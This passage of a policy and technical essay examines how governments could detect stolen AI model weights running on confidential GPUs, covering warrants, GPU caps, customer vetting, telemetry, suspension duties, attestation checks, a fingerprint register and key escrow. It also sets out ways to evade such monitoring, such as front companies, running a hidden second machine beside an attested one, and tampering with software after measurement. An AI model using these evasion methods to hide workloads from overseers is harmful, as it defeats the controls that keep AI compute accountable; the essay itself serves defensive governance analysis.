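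A general scanning law would still have to respect the rights of American customers on the same service. Congress could limit the law to foreigners abroad, but the provider often could not tell who was behind a front company. The thief could also set up its front in the United States to gain stronger protection, though that would put it within easy reach of American courts.

### Whose order binds the provider?

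A provider must obey the courts and police of the country where it operates. If a Malaysian company owns the servers, an American judge normally cannot order it to hand over anything unless it does enough business in the United States. American prosecutors would instead ask Malaysia for help under the two countries' legal-assistance treaty, and a Malaysian authority would issue the order.

American export law gives the US government another way to influence the provider. The November rule introduced a separate chip-licence requirement for five countries, including Malaysia, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. A Malaysian provider that refuses to check its customers may have trouble getting more chips, but the licence requirement does not authorise American police to search the server.

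Malaysia will also require data centres to disclose GPU imports and power use, its trade minister said in November, according to The Vanguard USA. These figures could help the government find unreported chips, but not stolen models. Malaysia's Criminal Procedure Code entitles police carrying out a search to computerised data, including any passwords or decryption codes they need to understand it, but a provider cannot supply codes it does not have.

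If the Malaysian data centre belongs to an American company's subsidiary, an American court could order the parent company to produce data stored there, provided the parent controls the subsidiary's systems. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under American jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", even if it is stored abroad. Congress passed it after Microsoft resisted a warrant for emails held in Ireland. If Malaysian law forbade the transfer, the parent company would face conflicting duties, and the American court might have to weigh the two countries' interests.

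Britain has broader powers over encryption. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, which can require it to remove electronic protection applied by the operator or on its behalf. The term "telecommunications operator" probably includes cloud providers. A renter who encrypts a weight file with its own key has applied that protection itself. It is less clear whether the processor's memory encryption counts as the provider's, and the minister must consider whether removing it is technically feasible.

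In early 2025, Britain reportedly gave Apple such a notice over an encrypted backup service whose keys only users held. Apple stopped offering the service to new British users rather than build a way in. A cloud provider could likewise stop offering confidential machines, but this would not give the government access to those already running.

British law is more promising for use against a single suspect. An equipment interference warrant authorises the state to hack or tamper with a device, and the state can require a telecommunications operator to take reasonably practicable steps to help. Such a warrant could probably cover fitting an interposer before the rental starts. The operation would target one machine and face all the technical difficulties of the attacks described earlier.

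### What a valid warrant yields

Suppose the legal obstacles are gone. The FBI has good evidence that a front company is running a stolen model, a judge signs a warrant for everything in the company's account, and the provider cooperates fully.

The provider can hand over readable account and usage records, but it can supply the weights only in encrypted form, so investigators cannot compare them with a fingerprint.

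Guessing the file's key is infeasible. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible values. A machine that tested a billion billion keys per second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try half of them.

The court could order the provider to decrypt the file, but the provider could not do so, and a genuine inability to comply is a defence to civil contempt. CALEA, the main American law on wiretap assistance, requires telephone carriers to decrypt a customer's messages only if they supplied the encryption and have the information needed to undo it. It also excludes information services, which would normally include cloud hosting.

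The result depends on who holds the file's key:

| Who holds the key | What the authorities can get |
|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service | The encrypted file and, if the service can export it, the key |
| An outside key service in a cooperative country | The file from the provider and perhaps the key from the service, under a second order |
| The renter alone, on machines in its own country | The encrypted file |

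In the last case, only people working for the state that stole the model could obey a decryption order. Britain can imprison someone who refuses to disclose a key they hold, for up to five years in a national-security case, but it would first have to find that person within its jurisdiction. If the state claimed immunity from such orders, it would be admitting that the front company belonged to it.

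The encrypted file is still worth keeping because investigators could decrypt it and run the fingerprint comparison if they later get the key from a defecting employee or a laptop seized by police. A copy of the encrypted memory is much less useful, since its key disappears when the virtual machine stops.

The provider can always obey an order to shut the server down. This would stop the model on that machine, but the renter could run its own copy elsewhere.

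## Should access to confidential GPUs be restricted?

A provider that cannot read what is on a renter's machine can still switch it off. NVIDIA writes that the operator "stays trusted for availability", meaning it can cut the power, block the network or refuse to launch the virtual machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a "control plane", the administrative tools for shutting down, copying or reconfiguring a service. Cloud companies typically keep these tools even when their staff cannot log in to a customer's machine.

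A government could set conditions on renting confidential GPUs without anyone seeing what runs on them. It could cap the number each customer may rent, require stricter identity checks, or make providers keep telemetry for longer or suspend a customer when officially notified. The closest existing schemes control who gets advanced chips, so most of the evidence on how such conditions work is indirect.

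### A cap on size

A cap would be easy to apply to ordinary rentals, because the provider has to switch confidential mode on. A renter with a whole physical server may be able to switch it on itself, so the provider would have to lock the BIOS settings or check the GPUs.

The cap would have to be very low to stop a thief. The table applies earlier estimates for a model with about a trillion parameters.

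| Confidential GPUs allowed per customer | What a thief could still do | Honest work it would block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run a much smaller model | Most confidential services that use large models |
| 8 | Serve a government department | Larger services, training of large models |
| 64 | Perhaps also retrain the whole model, slowly | The largest services, frontier training |
| About 330 B200s | Serve about 5,000 people at once | Frontier training |

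The last row matches the most computing power a data centre can provide to companies from the listed countries before the November export rule requires its suppliers to get a licence.

Capping the number of confidential GPUs in each machine would not be enough, because a renter could split a model across several machines. Azure's confidential machine with one 94 GB H100 is too small for Mistral Large 4, but six of them could hold its 4-bit weights with 39 GB to spare if each ran a different group of layers. The cap would also have to fall as memory per GPU grows, since four B300s have slightly more memory than eight H200s.

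A state could get round a cap on each customer by using more front companies. With a cap of eight GPUs, the service in the earlier example, with 10,000 people waiting for answers, would need 80 accounts. These could be spread across providers that would not see each other's customers. The export rule adds up computing power across linked data centres, but Holland & Knight explain that this applies only to sites whose networks let them operate as a single pool. The computing power used for separate copies of a model at unrelated companies would not be added together. A cap would work better against full retraining, because the GPUs used for it have to work together.

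Lawmakers would also struggle to define the scope of a cap. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, Amazon designed its Nitro System to keep its own operators out of customers' machines and promises this in its service terms. A rule about the GPU's confidential setting would miss such a service, while a broader rule could cover a large part of Amazon's cloud.

### Stricter checks on customers

Providers could run extra checks on customers who want confidential GPUs, such as requesting proof of who ultimately owns the company, visiting its offices and asking what it plans to run.

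Some of the strictest known checks are in the Gulf. In November 2025, the United States approved the export of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports that G42 thoroughly screens customers, workers and visitors, and does not let Chinese nationals work at its data centres. Microsoft, which has invested $1.5 billion in G42, says that a binding agreement between them also covers customer checks.

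By April 2026, the US government had acknowledged that G42's secure environment was operating, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). That gives little indication of whether the checks would catch a front company. The Commerce Department did not spell out the requirements in its announcement, and the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls for publishing them. Neither Semafor's report nor G42's description of its safeguards includes how many customers G42 has turned away or mentions any limit on confidential computing.

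An earlier American scheme let data centres apply for approval in advance. Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Data Center Validated End User Program* lists possible conditions, including on-site reviews by US officials and limits on the computing power supplied to countries of concern. The November rule abolished the scheme.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, suggests that a determined buyer can pass this kind of check. Alice Huang founded the company in 2023, and NVIDIA approved it within four days, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). It later became NVIDIA's largest customer in South-East Asia.

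According to NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation, server makers that wanted to sell NVIDIA systems at scale had to show that their customers had three years of corporate records and no Chinese majority ownership. Alice Huang reportedly bought the Singapore unit of an existing games company and renamed it, so the renamed company already had corporate records. Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, later used corporate records to link the company, through a network of other companies, to past Chinese state investment.

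American authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed helped to move restricted chips into China. The company says its business is lawful, and in mid-November The Daily Jagran's *Indonesian Police Raid Megaspeed's Office At US Request* noted that no public finding had established a breach of export rules. The allegations don't involve stolen models, but a state planning to run one could also buy a company old enough to produce three years of records, which an honest new start-up couldn't do.

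Stricter checks would still slow a state down and force more people to lie for it. They would also leave documents that investigators could follow later, as reporters did with Megaspeed.

### Keeping records for longer

Telemetry cannot distinguish a stolen model from a public one of the same size, and alarms based on it would mostly flag honest customers. Stored telemetry could still help once a developer discovers a theft and can say when the copy was taken and how large it was. Investigators could then look for accounts that uploaded about that much data soon afterwards and kept eight confidential GPUs busy. This works only if providers keep the records until the theft is discovered.

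Storing power readings would cost very little. Kimpson and colleagues found that two readings a second were enough to detect training. At that rate, each server would produce about 63 million readings a year, which would take up half a gigabyte at eight bytes each. Records of individual network packets would be much larger. They would also be more sensitive, because they could reveal which model a hospital uses and when its doctors use it.

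A thief could wait months before uploading a stolen model, or pad the file to change its size. But a front company would find it harder to hide how many GPUs it rented and for how long.

According to Semafor, G42 in the Gulf watches for changes in computing levels that might mean a customer is building a very large model. This monitoring would be unlikely to detect a front company running a finished model on one server. G42 also plans to track the use of its chips cryptographically, but has published few details.

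### Suspension on official notice

A suspension duty would require a provider to stop a named customer's machines and refuse to rent it new ones. The provider would not need to know what the machines were running.

Companies already act on official listings. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that DayOne Data Centers dropped Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, after the United States added Speedmatrix to a trade blacklist. NVIDIA had put Megaspeed and a subsidiary on its own block list in 2025, according to NDTV, but refusing to sell a company more chips does not disable those it already has.

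The duty would have to work much faster than current export rules. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that providers already above the new limit have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. A renter could copy the 8-bit weights of Mistral Large 4 to another provider in about 14 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, and probably has another copy at home.

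Switching the machine off also destroys the decrypted weights, which are the best evidence, so a notice should require the provider to preserve the encrypted file, account details and telemetry first. With a warrant, investigators might instead have the provider announce routine maintenance and restart the renter's virtual machine on a server with an interposer already fitted to its memory. If the renter's key service accepted the forged attestation, it would send the key again. This would avoid having to prepare the server before the original rental, but nobody is publicly known to have tried it.

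A mistaken notice could do serious harm, for instance by shutting down a system that doctors rely on. The provider could not look inside the machine to find the mistake, so the customer would need a quick way to challenge the notice in court.

Some services might also lose the ability to comply with a suspension law. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest restricting operators' access to the control plane as a further protection for customers. The law would have to ensure that someone could still stop a machine, even if a technician had to unplug it.

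### Who else needs the protection?

AI developers, like someone running a stolen model, want confidential computing because it hides the model from whoever operates the hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe developers placing their models in public clouds, in smaller data centres closer to users, and on customers' own premises.

RAND, an American research institute, has defined five security levels for model weights. The top two are meant to withstand theft attempts by attackers up to and including the most capable states, and RAND recommends them for models with dangerous capabilities. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at both levels when it is available. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a guide to AI security, lists AMD's SEV and Intel's TDX among the available products.

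Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that, for the most dangerous models, a developer may want to keep the weights confidential from the start of training, even from its own staff. One way is to train on confidential GPUs, but a frontier model would need thousands of them, and every cap in the table would forbid this on rented servers.

Current hardware does not meet RAND's full standard, which includes protection against physical attacks. The cheap interposers described earlier defeat the security of the processors that confidential GPUs depend on. Confidential computing is still useful against a remote intruder who takes over the hypervisor, or a dishonest administrator who never opens the server.

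Customers with sensitive data have other reasons to want confidential computing. NVIDIA names patient records among the data that organisations keep out of the public cloud, and banks have similar worries about their clients' accounts. In September 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault, a service that gives each business its own deployment of Cohere's models. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the aim is to prevent both Cohere and the cloud provider from seeing customers' data. Cohere also plans to publish the software that runs the service, so that outside auditors can check that it does not log or leak anything.

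Businesses do act on these worries. Kerner cites reports that NVIDIA, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after a change to its data-retention policy.

Cohere charges nothing extra for the confidential version. If other companies do the same, many customers will use the protection without thinking much about it, so a request for confidential GPUs will be poor evidence that the customer has something to hide.

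A restriction could also cause thefts. Suppose, with invented figures, that developers have 300 confidential deployments of valuable models, and that removing the protection raises the chance of theft from each by 0.1 percentage points a year. The expected number of extra thefts is

*300 × 0.001 = 0.3 a year*

or about one every three years. The restriction would have to stop thieves more often than that to reduce the number of stolen models in use. Even then, preventing a theft is worth more than catching the thief afterwards, because the thief may already have used the model or passed it on.

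The increase in risk could be much smaller, since developers ran models on rented GPUs before confidential GPUs existed and have other defences. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the increase, so a government considering a broad restriction should first ask developers which deployments depend on confidential GPUs.

### Could verified developers be exempt?

Few companies train frontier models, and governments know who they are. If an exemption covered 270 of the 300 deployments in the example, the expected number of extra thefts would fall to about one every 33 years.

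Export rules already make such exceptions. Companies headquartered in the United States can receive advanced chips in Malaysia and four other countries without the new licence, but they must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). According to Holland & Knight, the rule exempts transactions for the United Arab Emirates that involve only preapproved entities.

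An exemption for confidential GPUs would be harder to design, because the developer of a model is often not the one renting the servers. A hospital, for example, may rent servers to run a developer's model. The exemption would then have to apply to the model instead of the renter, and the provider would need proof that a registered developer had released the key. Getting that proof requires checking the workload itself without turning off the protection.

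An exemption for developers would also leave out the many honest users who have no weights to protect, such as a hospital that runs a public model but wants to hide its patients' records. The government could add hospitals, banks and law firms to the list, but each new category would give front companies another kind of business to pose as. New developers would be at a disadvantage too, since they need to protect their first valuable model before they have a reputation. If each country exempted mainly its own companies, a firm like Cohere might be protected in Canada but not elsewhere.

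An exemption would greatly reduce the theft problem, but a low cap would still do some harm. The exemption fits better with stricter identity checks, which an established developer or hospital could pass quickly while others would face more questions.

### Where would the thief go instead?

A front company that failed one provider's checks could try another. Some networks that rent out machines from many independent owners may do little to vet customers, and confidential computing is especially useful there because the renter has little reason to trust the owner. The state might have to accept a less reliable service, but it needs only one server.

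The United States can pressure uncooperative providers through their supply of chips. According to The Vanguard USA, the Commerce Department also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and could respond with import restrictions or blacklisting. These measures are much more useful against large data centres that keep buying chips than against a small company that already has a few eight-GPU servers.

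The state could also avoid renting GPUs. NVIDIA lists Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro among its partners for confidential systems that organisations run themselves. A front company could buy one of these servers and install it in its own building, so there would be no cloud provider to check anything. Tracing hardware can be difficult even for the police. When Indonesian officers searched Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request, they found server racks but no GPUs, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026).

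A thief who is denied confidential GPUs can most simply run the stolen model on an ordinary rented server and rely on the provider not looking. Restricting access would therefore help only if someone later had a reason and the legal authority to inspect the server, and it would help less if the thief's front company had rented a whole physical server.

This makes a general cap hard to justify. It would take protection away from many honest customers to allow a few inspections, and the most careful thieves would go elsewhere. A suspension duty and longer record-keeping would burden honest customers much less, and both would still be useful once intelligence from another source had identified the front company.

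## Can a workload be checked without exposing it to the provider?

A program running inside a confidential machine can read memory that the provider cannot. If the hardware attests to that program, the provider can rely on the result of one agreed check, such as whether the machine holds a stolen model, without seeing anything else. Someone running a stolen model would not volunteer for the check, so the provider would have to make it a condition of renting confidential GPUs.

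Researchers have worked out several ways to build such a check, mostly for purposes other than catching thieves.

### An approved serving program

The provider could require renters to use a serving program that a regulator has approved. *AGAPECert* (2022), a scheme for certifying facts about private data, works on this principle. The regulator and the data's owner both approve the code in advance, and the regulator knows which attestation report the code should produce. For rented GPUs, the steps could be:

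1. The regulator reviews an image containing an operating system, drivers and an inference server, and publishes the image's hash.
2. The renter starts that image in a confidential machine.
3. The provider sends the machine a fresh random number and receives signed reports from the processor and the GPUs.
4. The provider compares the image's hash with the published one and checks that the reports come from the chips in its own server.
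5. The renter does its own attestation check and then sends in the key to its weights.

Companies that protect their own models already use most of this procedure. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the parties agree on signed software, measured builds, permitted network connections and logging rules, and don't need to read all of each other's source code. In NVIDIA's version the model's owner approves the measurements, whereas here the regulator would.

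The provider learns which program is running but doesn't see the weights or the users' questions. The provider relies on the chip makers for honest reports and on the regulator for a competent review. Outsiders can check part of that review if the image builds reproducibly. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that one person can expose a substitution by rebuilding the image, getting a different hash and publishing it.

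Approval means little if the program will run any code it receives. Trask and colleagues give the example of an image with an SSH server, which would let an administrator log in remotely and change the software after the hardware had signed its report. Plug-ins create the same problem. So do model files, because some common formats can contain code that runs when a program opens the file. An approved program would therefore have to accept weights only as plain tables of numbers. If the model writes code for its users, that code would have to run on another machine.

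These limits would inconvenience honest developers, who often write their own serving software and treat it as a trade secret. Trask and colleagues, from Google, the non-profit OpenMined and several other organisations, tried a compromise when they tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with secret benchmark questions. They put the model and the questions in a confidential machine with one H100, to hide the questions from Google and the weights from the testers. Both sides had to approve the code before it ran, but the design lets either side hide part of its code if that part uses only agreed operations that cannot send data out, such as adding tables of numbers.

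The pilot did not fully achieve this. Gemini depended on proprietary components that Google found too laborious to replace, so some code was neither inspected nor included on the list. The testers knew this and went ahead. They also relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the attestation. According to Trask and colleagues, legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing speed. A regulator would have to repeat that work whenever a developer updated its software.

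The list of permitted operations also doesn't prevent someone from running a stolen model. It keeps hidden code from leaking data, but a stolen model needs only multiplication, addition and a few similar operations. An approved program will serve stolen weights just as it serves public ones unless it also records which weights it loads.

### After the first check

An attestation describes only the moment when the hardware makes it, so the approved program has to measure every model it loads, not just the first.

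The software can also change after it is measured at start-up. Gloria Z notes that an intruder who takes over the operating system's kernel could replace programs, swap shared libraries or edit settings without changing that measurement. Including a checking program in the image also doesn't prove that it ran. The usual remedy is a very small image that has no command shell, package manager or remote login and does not load weights until verification has finished.

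The provider should also repeat the check at times the renter cannot predict. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured about 1.18 seconds for a full attestation on a machine with an Intel processor and an H200 GPU, so hourly checks would take about 0.03% of the running time. The machine was a pre-production model whose reports Intel's standard tool could not verify, so the figure is only a guide.

Gloria Z also describes an operator who starts a second confidential machine beside the attested one. Neither machine can see the other, so the attested machine's reports would look perfect. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, diverting 1% of them would give the operator about

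*100 GPUs × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 10²⁴ operations*

in 100 days, the strict limit in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. This trick matters most when the data centre's operator is the suspect. An honest cloud provider knows which virtual machines it has started and can demand a report from each. If the renter has a whole physical server and runs the hypervisor, the provider would instead have to account for every GPU in it by its identifier.

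This design is not yet ready for regulators to use. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) estimates that attested inference is two to three years away. The hardware exists, but Ansari found that Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not offer it through their main AI services. Ansari's earlier companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, was more cautious about attesting AI workloads in general, concluding that this still needs research before a regulator could depend on it. *Beyond Training* also assessed twenty ways of governing models in use, including attested inference, and judged none adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself.

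### A licence from the chip maker

The chip maker, rather than the provider, could enforce the approved list. The processor would start a confidential machine only if its image carried a licence signed by the manufacturer or a regulator.

Intel once had a similar power over SGX, its older technology for protecting single programs. SGX protects a program from the operating system only in production mode, because debug mode leaves the program readable. According to *SGXIO* (2017), a component called the launch enclave gave Intel full control over which programs ran in which mode. This was controversial, and Intel later let server owners choose their own launch key.

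A licence would also bind a front company that had bought its own server and so had no cloud provider to make demands of it. But the licence would cover the software image, not the weights, so someone with stolen weights could still run them in a licensed program. It would also let one company, or a government able to give that company orders, decide whose software gets protection anywhere in the world.

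### Inspecting a secret program

A regulator that approves software images has to see them, but a renter could keep its program secret if a checker inside the protected machine examined it before launch.

The idea goes back to a 2017 system by Nguyen and Ganapathy, in *EnGarde*, at Rutgers University. They observed that SGX had reversed the usual relationship between a cloud company and its customers. The company could no longer spy on a program, but it also could not tell whether the program was running a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. EnGarde works as follows:

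1. The provider and the customer agree on rules that the program must obey, and both examine the checker's code.
2. The provider creates an enclave, SGX's protected area, containing only the checker.
3. The customer uses attestation to confirm that the enclave contains that checker, and sends in its program encrypted.
4. The checker decrypts the program, turns its machine code back into readable instructions and tests them against the rules.
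5. If the program passes, the checker tells the provider which memory pages contain code. The provider's system makes those pages impossible to change and forbids the others to run as code.

The provider learns whether the program obeys the rules and where its code sits in memory. Both the provider and the customer have to trust Intel and the checker. The customer also has to trust that the checker has no hidden channel for sending information out, a problem Nguyen and Ganapathy left to later research.

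The researchers tested three rules on seven programs. One rule required a program to use a particular version of a standard library, and the checker enforced it by hashing each library function that the program called. The largest program, the web server Nginx, had 262,228 instructions. Reading and checking it took about 0.57 seconds, and it then ran at its normal speed. These times are estimates because the researchers used a software emulator of SGX.

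Later systems built on the same idea. In *Confidential Attestation* (2020), a public checker inside the enclave uses an accompanying proof to verify that a hidden program follows the agreed policies. Checking a proof generally takes less code than analysing a program from scratch, and a small checker is easier for both sides to examine. *Towards Efficiently Establishing Mutual Distrust Between Host Application and Enclave for SGX* (2020) places inspection code in the enclave. This code can run again later and returns one bit, pass or fail.

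None of this finds stolen weights, because EnGarde separates code from data in memory and analyses only the code, while a model's weights are data. Much AI software is also written in Python, which is run by another program called an interpreter. A checker of this kind would examine the interpreter and treat the Python as data. EnGarde also assumes that nobody has deliberately scrambled the code to make it hard to analyse, an unsafe assumption about a state's engineers.

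Inspection could still support a check on the weights. The agreed rules could require the renter's secret program to include a particular measuring routine and call it before loading any model. That would suit honest developers who don't want a regulator to read their serving software.

### Comparing the weights with a register

The most direct design puts a checker inside the confidential machine to compare the renter's model with a list of protected models. The checker reports only "match" or "no match".

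The list, or register, would hold a compact fingerprint for each model, because an exact hash would miss a copy the thief had compressed or trained further. The table shows an example of one check, with an invented random number (7c41) and list number (412).

| Step | From | To | Message | What the provider can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer | Register | The fingerprint of its model | Nothing |
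| 2 | Provider | Renter's machine | "Check against list 412", with the number 7c41 | Everything |
| 3 | Renter's machine | Register | Attestation of the checker, with a temporary public key | The attestation |
| 4 | Register | Renter's machine | List 412, signed, and encrypted with that key | Only its size |
| 5 | Renter's machine | Provider | "7c41, list 412, no match", with a new attestation | Everything |

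Between steps 4 and 5, the checker calculates the fingerprint of the loaded weights and compares it with each entry on the list. It then puts a hash of its answer in the 64 free bytes of the processor's report, so the processor's signature covers the answer. The number 7c41 shows that the answer is new, and the list number shows that the checker did not use a list from before the theft.

The provider treats a missing answer as a failure. After a match, it preserves the encrypted file and notifies whoever the law requires. The exchange must happen again each time the program loads a model.

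The closest prototype comes from Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*. It extends Laminator, a 2025 system that could attest only small classifiers running on a processor. The new version runs on an Intel processor with an H100. It hashes the model, the question and the answer, and gets the hardware to sign the result. The researchers measured the cost for Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights take up 15 GB:

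| Task | Without the proof | With the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answering one question | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds |
| A session of 50 questions | 227 seconds | 256 seconds |
| Compressing the model | 774 seconds | 813 seconds |

Nearly all the extra time went on hashing the weights, which took 27 to 28 seconds, while the attestation took about a second. At that speed, hashing Mistral Large 4's 8-bit weights would take about 32 minutes. Hashing them in 32 parts at the same time could reduce this to about a minute, which is bearable because hashing happens only when a model loads.

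The prototype uses exact hashes, so it would not recognise a modified copy of a stolen model. But it could help honest customers who have modified a model for legitimate reasons. When it compresses a model or trains it further, it can sign the hashes of both versions. A company could then prove, for example, that its 4-bit file came from a particular public model without showing the file to anyone.

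A working system would also have to protect the checker from the renter's program, since both run in the same machine. The 2020 work on mutual distrust describes one such danger in SGX. When something interrupts the inspection code, the processor saves that code's working values where other parts of the enclave might alter them. The checker must also inspect the right copy of the weights. Gloria Z warns that a hash taken too early during loading may not cover everything that affects the model.

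Physical attacks are less of a threat here than when the provider is the suspect, because the renter has the reason to fake the answer but the server is in the provider's building. A state could buy a similar server, extract its attestation key and sign a false "no match", but the provider would reject a report from any chip it did not own. This protection disappears if the provider is helping the thief.

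### Does one bit give anything away?

A single "no match" reveals very little, but a provider that could choose the list could learn much more. Suppose it wants to know which of 1,000 public models a hospital uses. It runs a check with 500 of them on the list, then repeats the check with half of the models that remain possible each time. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, ten checks would identify the model. The machine should therefore accept only lists that the register has signed, and everyone should receive the same list.

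Gloria Z suggests another test for customers who say they are running a public model, which needs no list of secret models. The provider asks for a quick calculation on a random part of the public weights, and a machine that does not have those weights in GPU memory cannot answer in time. A B200 GPU can read 100 GB from its own memory in about 13 milliseconds. Fetching the same amount over the encrypted link from the processor would take 10 seconds, even at the highest speed Asad and Grunseid measured.

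A server that passes this test may also have no memory left for a second model. Mistral Large 4 at 8 bits leaves 414 GB free on eight B200s, too little for another model of that size even at 4 bits. Eight B300s could hold both. The renter could also forward the question to another server that holds the public weights, so the provider would have to block outside connections during the test. Nobody appears to have tried such a test at frontier scale.

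### Who keeps the register?

Chantasantitam and colleagues write that a "trusted authority" supplies the reference values. For hardware, companies such as Intel and NVIDIA do this, but no existing body supplies them for stolen models.

A government agency could investigate and punish false entries in the register, but foreign providers might suspect it of blocking models for political reasons. An industry body would understand the technology, but its members would be deciding what their competitors' customers may run. A chip maker could add the register to the signing system everyone already uses, but that would give the company even more power. An agency in one country with outside auditors may be the most realistic start, but a provider in Malaysia would need its own government to recognise the register.

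The rules for adding a model to the list matter at least as much. If the list included only models known to be stolen, the check would miss every theft the developer had not noticed. Listing all closed models would avoid this, but it would falsely flag honest customers, such as a hospital that runs a developer's model on rented servers with permission. The developer could give each licensed customer a signed permit, and the checker would report a match only when it found no permit. This would meet the earlier objection that an exemption for verified developers must apply to the model, not the renter.

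Each entry would need some proof of ownership. Besides comparing new fingerprints with those of public models, the register's operators could ask for training records and a sworn statement, publish a log of who added what and when, and let affected customers appeal. These rules would not prevent every misuse, because once providers must stop any model on a list, a government can demand that they add one it merely dislikes.

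The developer also has to trust the register with its models' fingerprints. Someone who stole a model could use even a compact fingerprint to test whether altering the model would hide it from the check, so the register encrypts the list of fingerprints and sends it only to an attested checker.

### Keys in escrow

The warrant in the earlier example produced a file that only the thief could decrypt. A law could prevent this by requiring key escrow, in which an outside party keeps a copy of the key for use under a court order.

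The renter could hand over the wrong key, so the approved program would have to create the storage key inside the confidential machine, encrypt a copy for the escrow holders and give that copy to the provider. With a warrant, investigators would collect the encrypted file and the encrypted key from the provider. The escrow holders would decrypt the key, and an expert could then compare the complete weights with the developer's. This process would show the whole model to the investigators without revealing anything to the provider.

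With a more far-reaching option, a built-in access route, a court-signed command would make the machine copy out its weights, or its entire memory, including users' questions. This would work even if the renter had deleted the stored file.

Governments and cryptographers have argued about such schemes since 1993, when the United States proposed the Clipper chip for encrypted telephones. Two government agencies would each have held half of every chip's key. The following year, the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could encrypt their calls and keep the agencies from reading them by sending a false version of the data needed to find the key. This was possible because the chip's check on that data was only 16 bits long. Few people bought the phones, and the government gave up the plan.

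Opponents of escrow raise several other objections:

- A store of keys is a valuable target. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the police wiretapping functions in Vodafone Greece's network to tap about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.
- Other governments will demand the same access, and a company that agrees to one request will find it hard to refuse the next.
- Escrow holders can abuse their access or obey an improper order. Nguyen and Ganapathy rejected a trusted third party for EnGarde partly because a government could subpoena it.
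- Criminals can use other encryption, so the law mainly weakens the security of honest people.

Supporters reply that a court should be able to search a server as it can search a house, and that good design reduces the danger. Splitting the key is the best-known safeguard. In a toy version with the key 7, choose a random number, say 5, and give holder *x* the share

*(7 + 5x) mod 11*

The three holders get 1, 6 and 0. Any two of them can work out the key. For example, subtracting the first share from the second gives 5, and subtracting 5 from the first share gives −4, so the key is 7 modulo 11. One share alone fits every possible key equally well, so a thief would have to steal two. Real systems use the same method with much larger numbers.

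The reply about safeguards is stronger for rented GPUs than for telephones. There are far fewer large machines that support confidential computing than there are phones, companies own them, and an attested program can prevent the trick that defeated Clipper. A thief who broke into the escrow system would also need the encrypted files, which the providers hold.

The objection about targets is stronger here too, because the keys would protect the weights of honest developers. In the earlier hypothetical example of 300 confidential deployments, one attack on the escrow system could expose all 300 to anyone who also had access to the providers' storage. A law meant to catch people running stolen models could therefore help others steal more models. Foreign customers would also have reason to avoid any country that required escrow.

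A register check can determine whether the model is a copy, which is the main question, without creating this risk. Escrow would add better evidence for a trial, because an expert could study the full weights and defend the conclusion. That may justify keeping one suspect's weights under a court order, but it hardly justifies keeping every renter's keys.

### Can anyone check the chips?

All these designs depend on accurate reports from the hardware. Gloria Z, writing in June 2026 as part of a MIRI fellowship, finds confidential computing promising for AI monitoring but says the biggest problem is hardware auditability, the ability of outsiders to verify how a chip works without trusting the manufacturer.

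Gloria Z's argument in favour is partly commercial. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and others already use protected machines to show customers that nobody can read their chats. This requires them to publish software for inspection and keep records of each release, and an inspector could use the same evidence. On this view, a regulator could then require every request to pass through safety filters and leave an entry in a tamper-evident log, without reading anyone's conversations.

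The hardware is harder for outsiders to check than the software. They can rebuild software from its source code and compare hashes, but they cannot do this with a chip. A chip's design is usually secret, and publishing it would not prove that the factory followed it. If an inspector visits the factory, everyone else has to trust the inspector. Gloria Z also sees no settled way to remove the dependence on the manufacturer's keys.

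Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for a chip's security components, some of which have reached commercial products. Publishing the design of a small security component is much easier than publishing the design of a whole GPU. Gloria Z expects progress to continue and treats most of the known attacks as problems that engineers can fix. But a treaty would probably need chip makers from more than one country.

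How serious this gap is depends on who has to trust the check. An American provider looking for a model stolen from an American company may be content to trust NVIDIA. A Chinese regulator probably would not trust NVIDIA enough to accept a "no match" result, and an honest customer in a third country might doubt that the checker sends out only one bit.

### Locking the weights before anyone steals them

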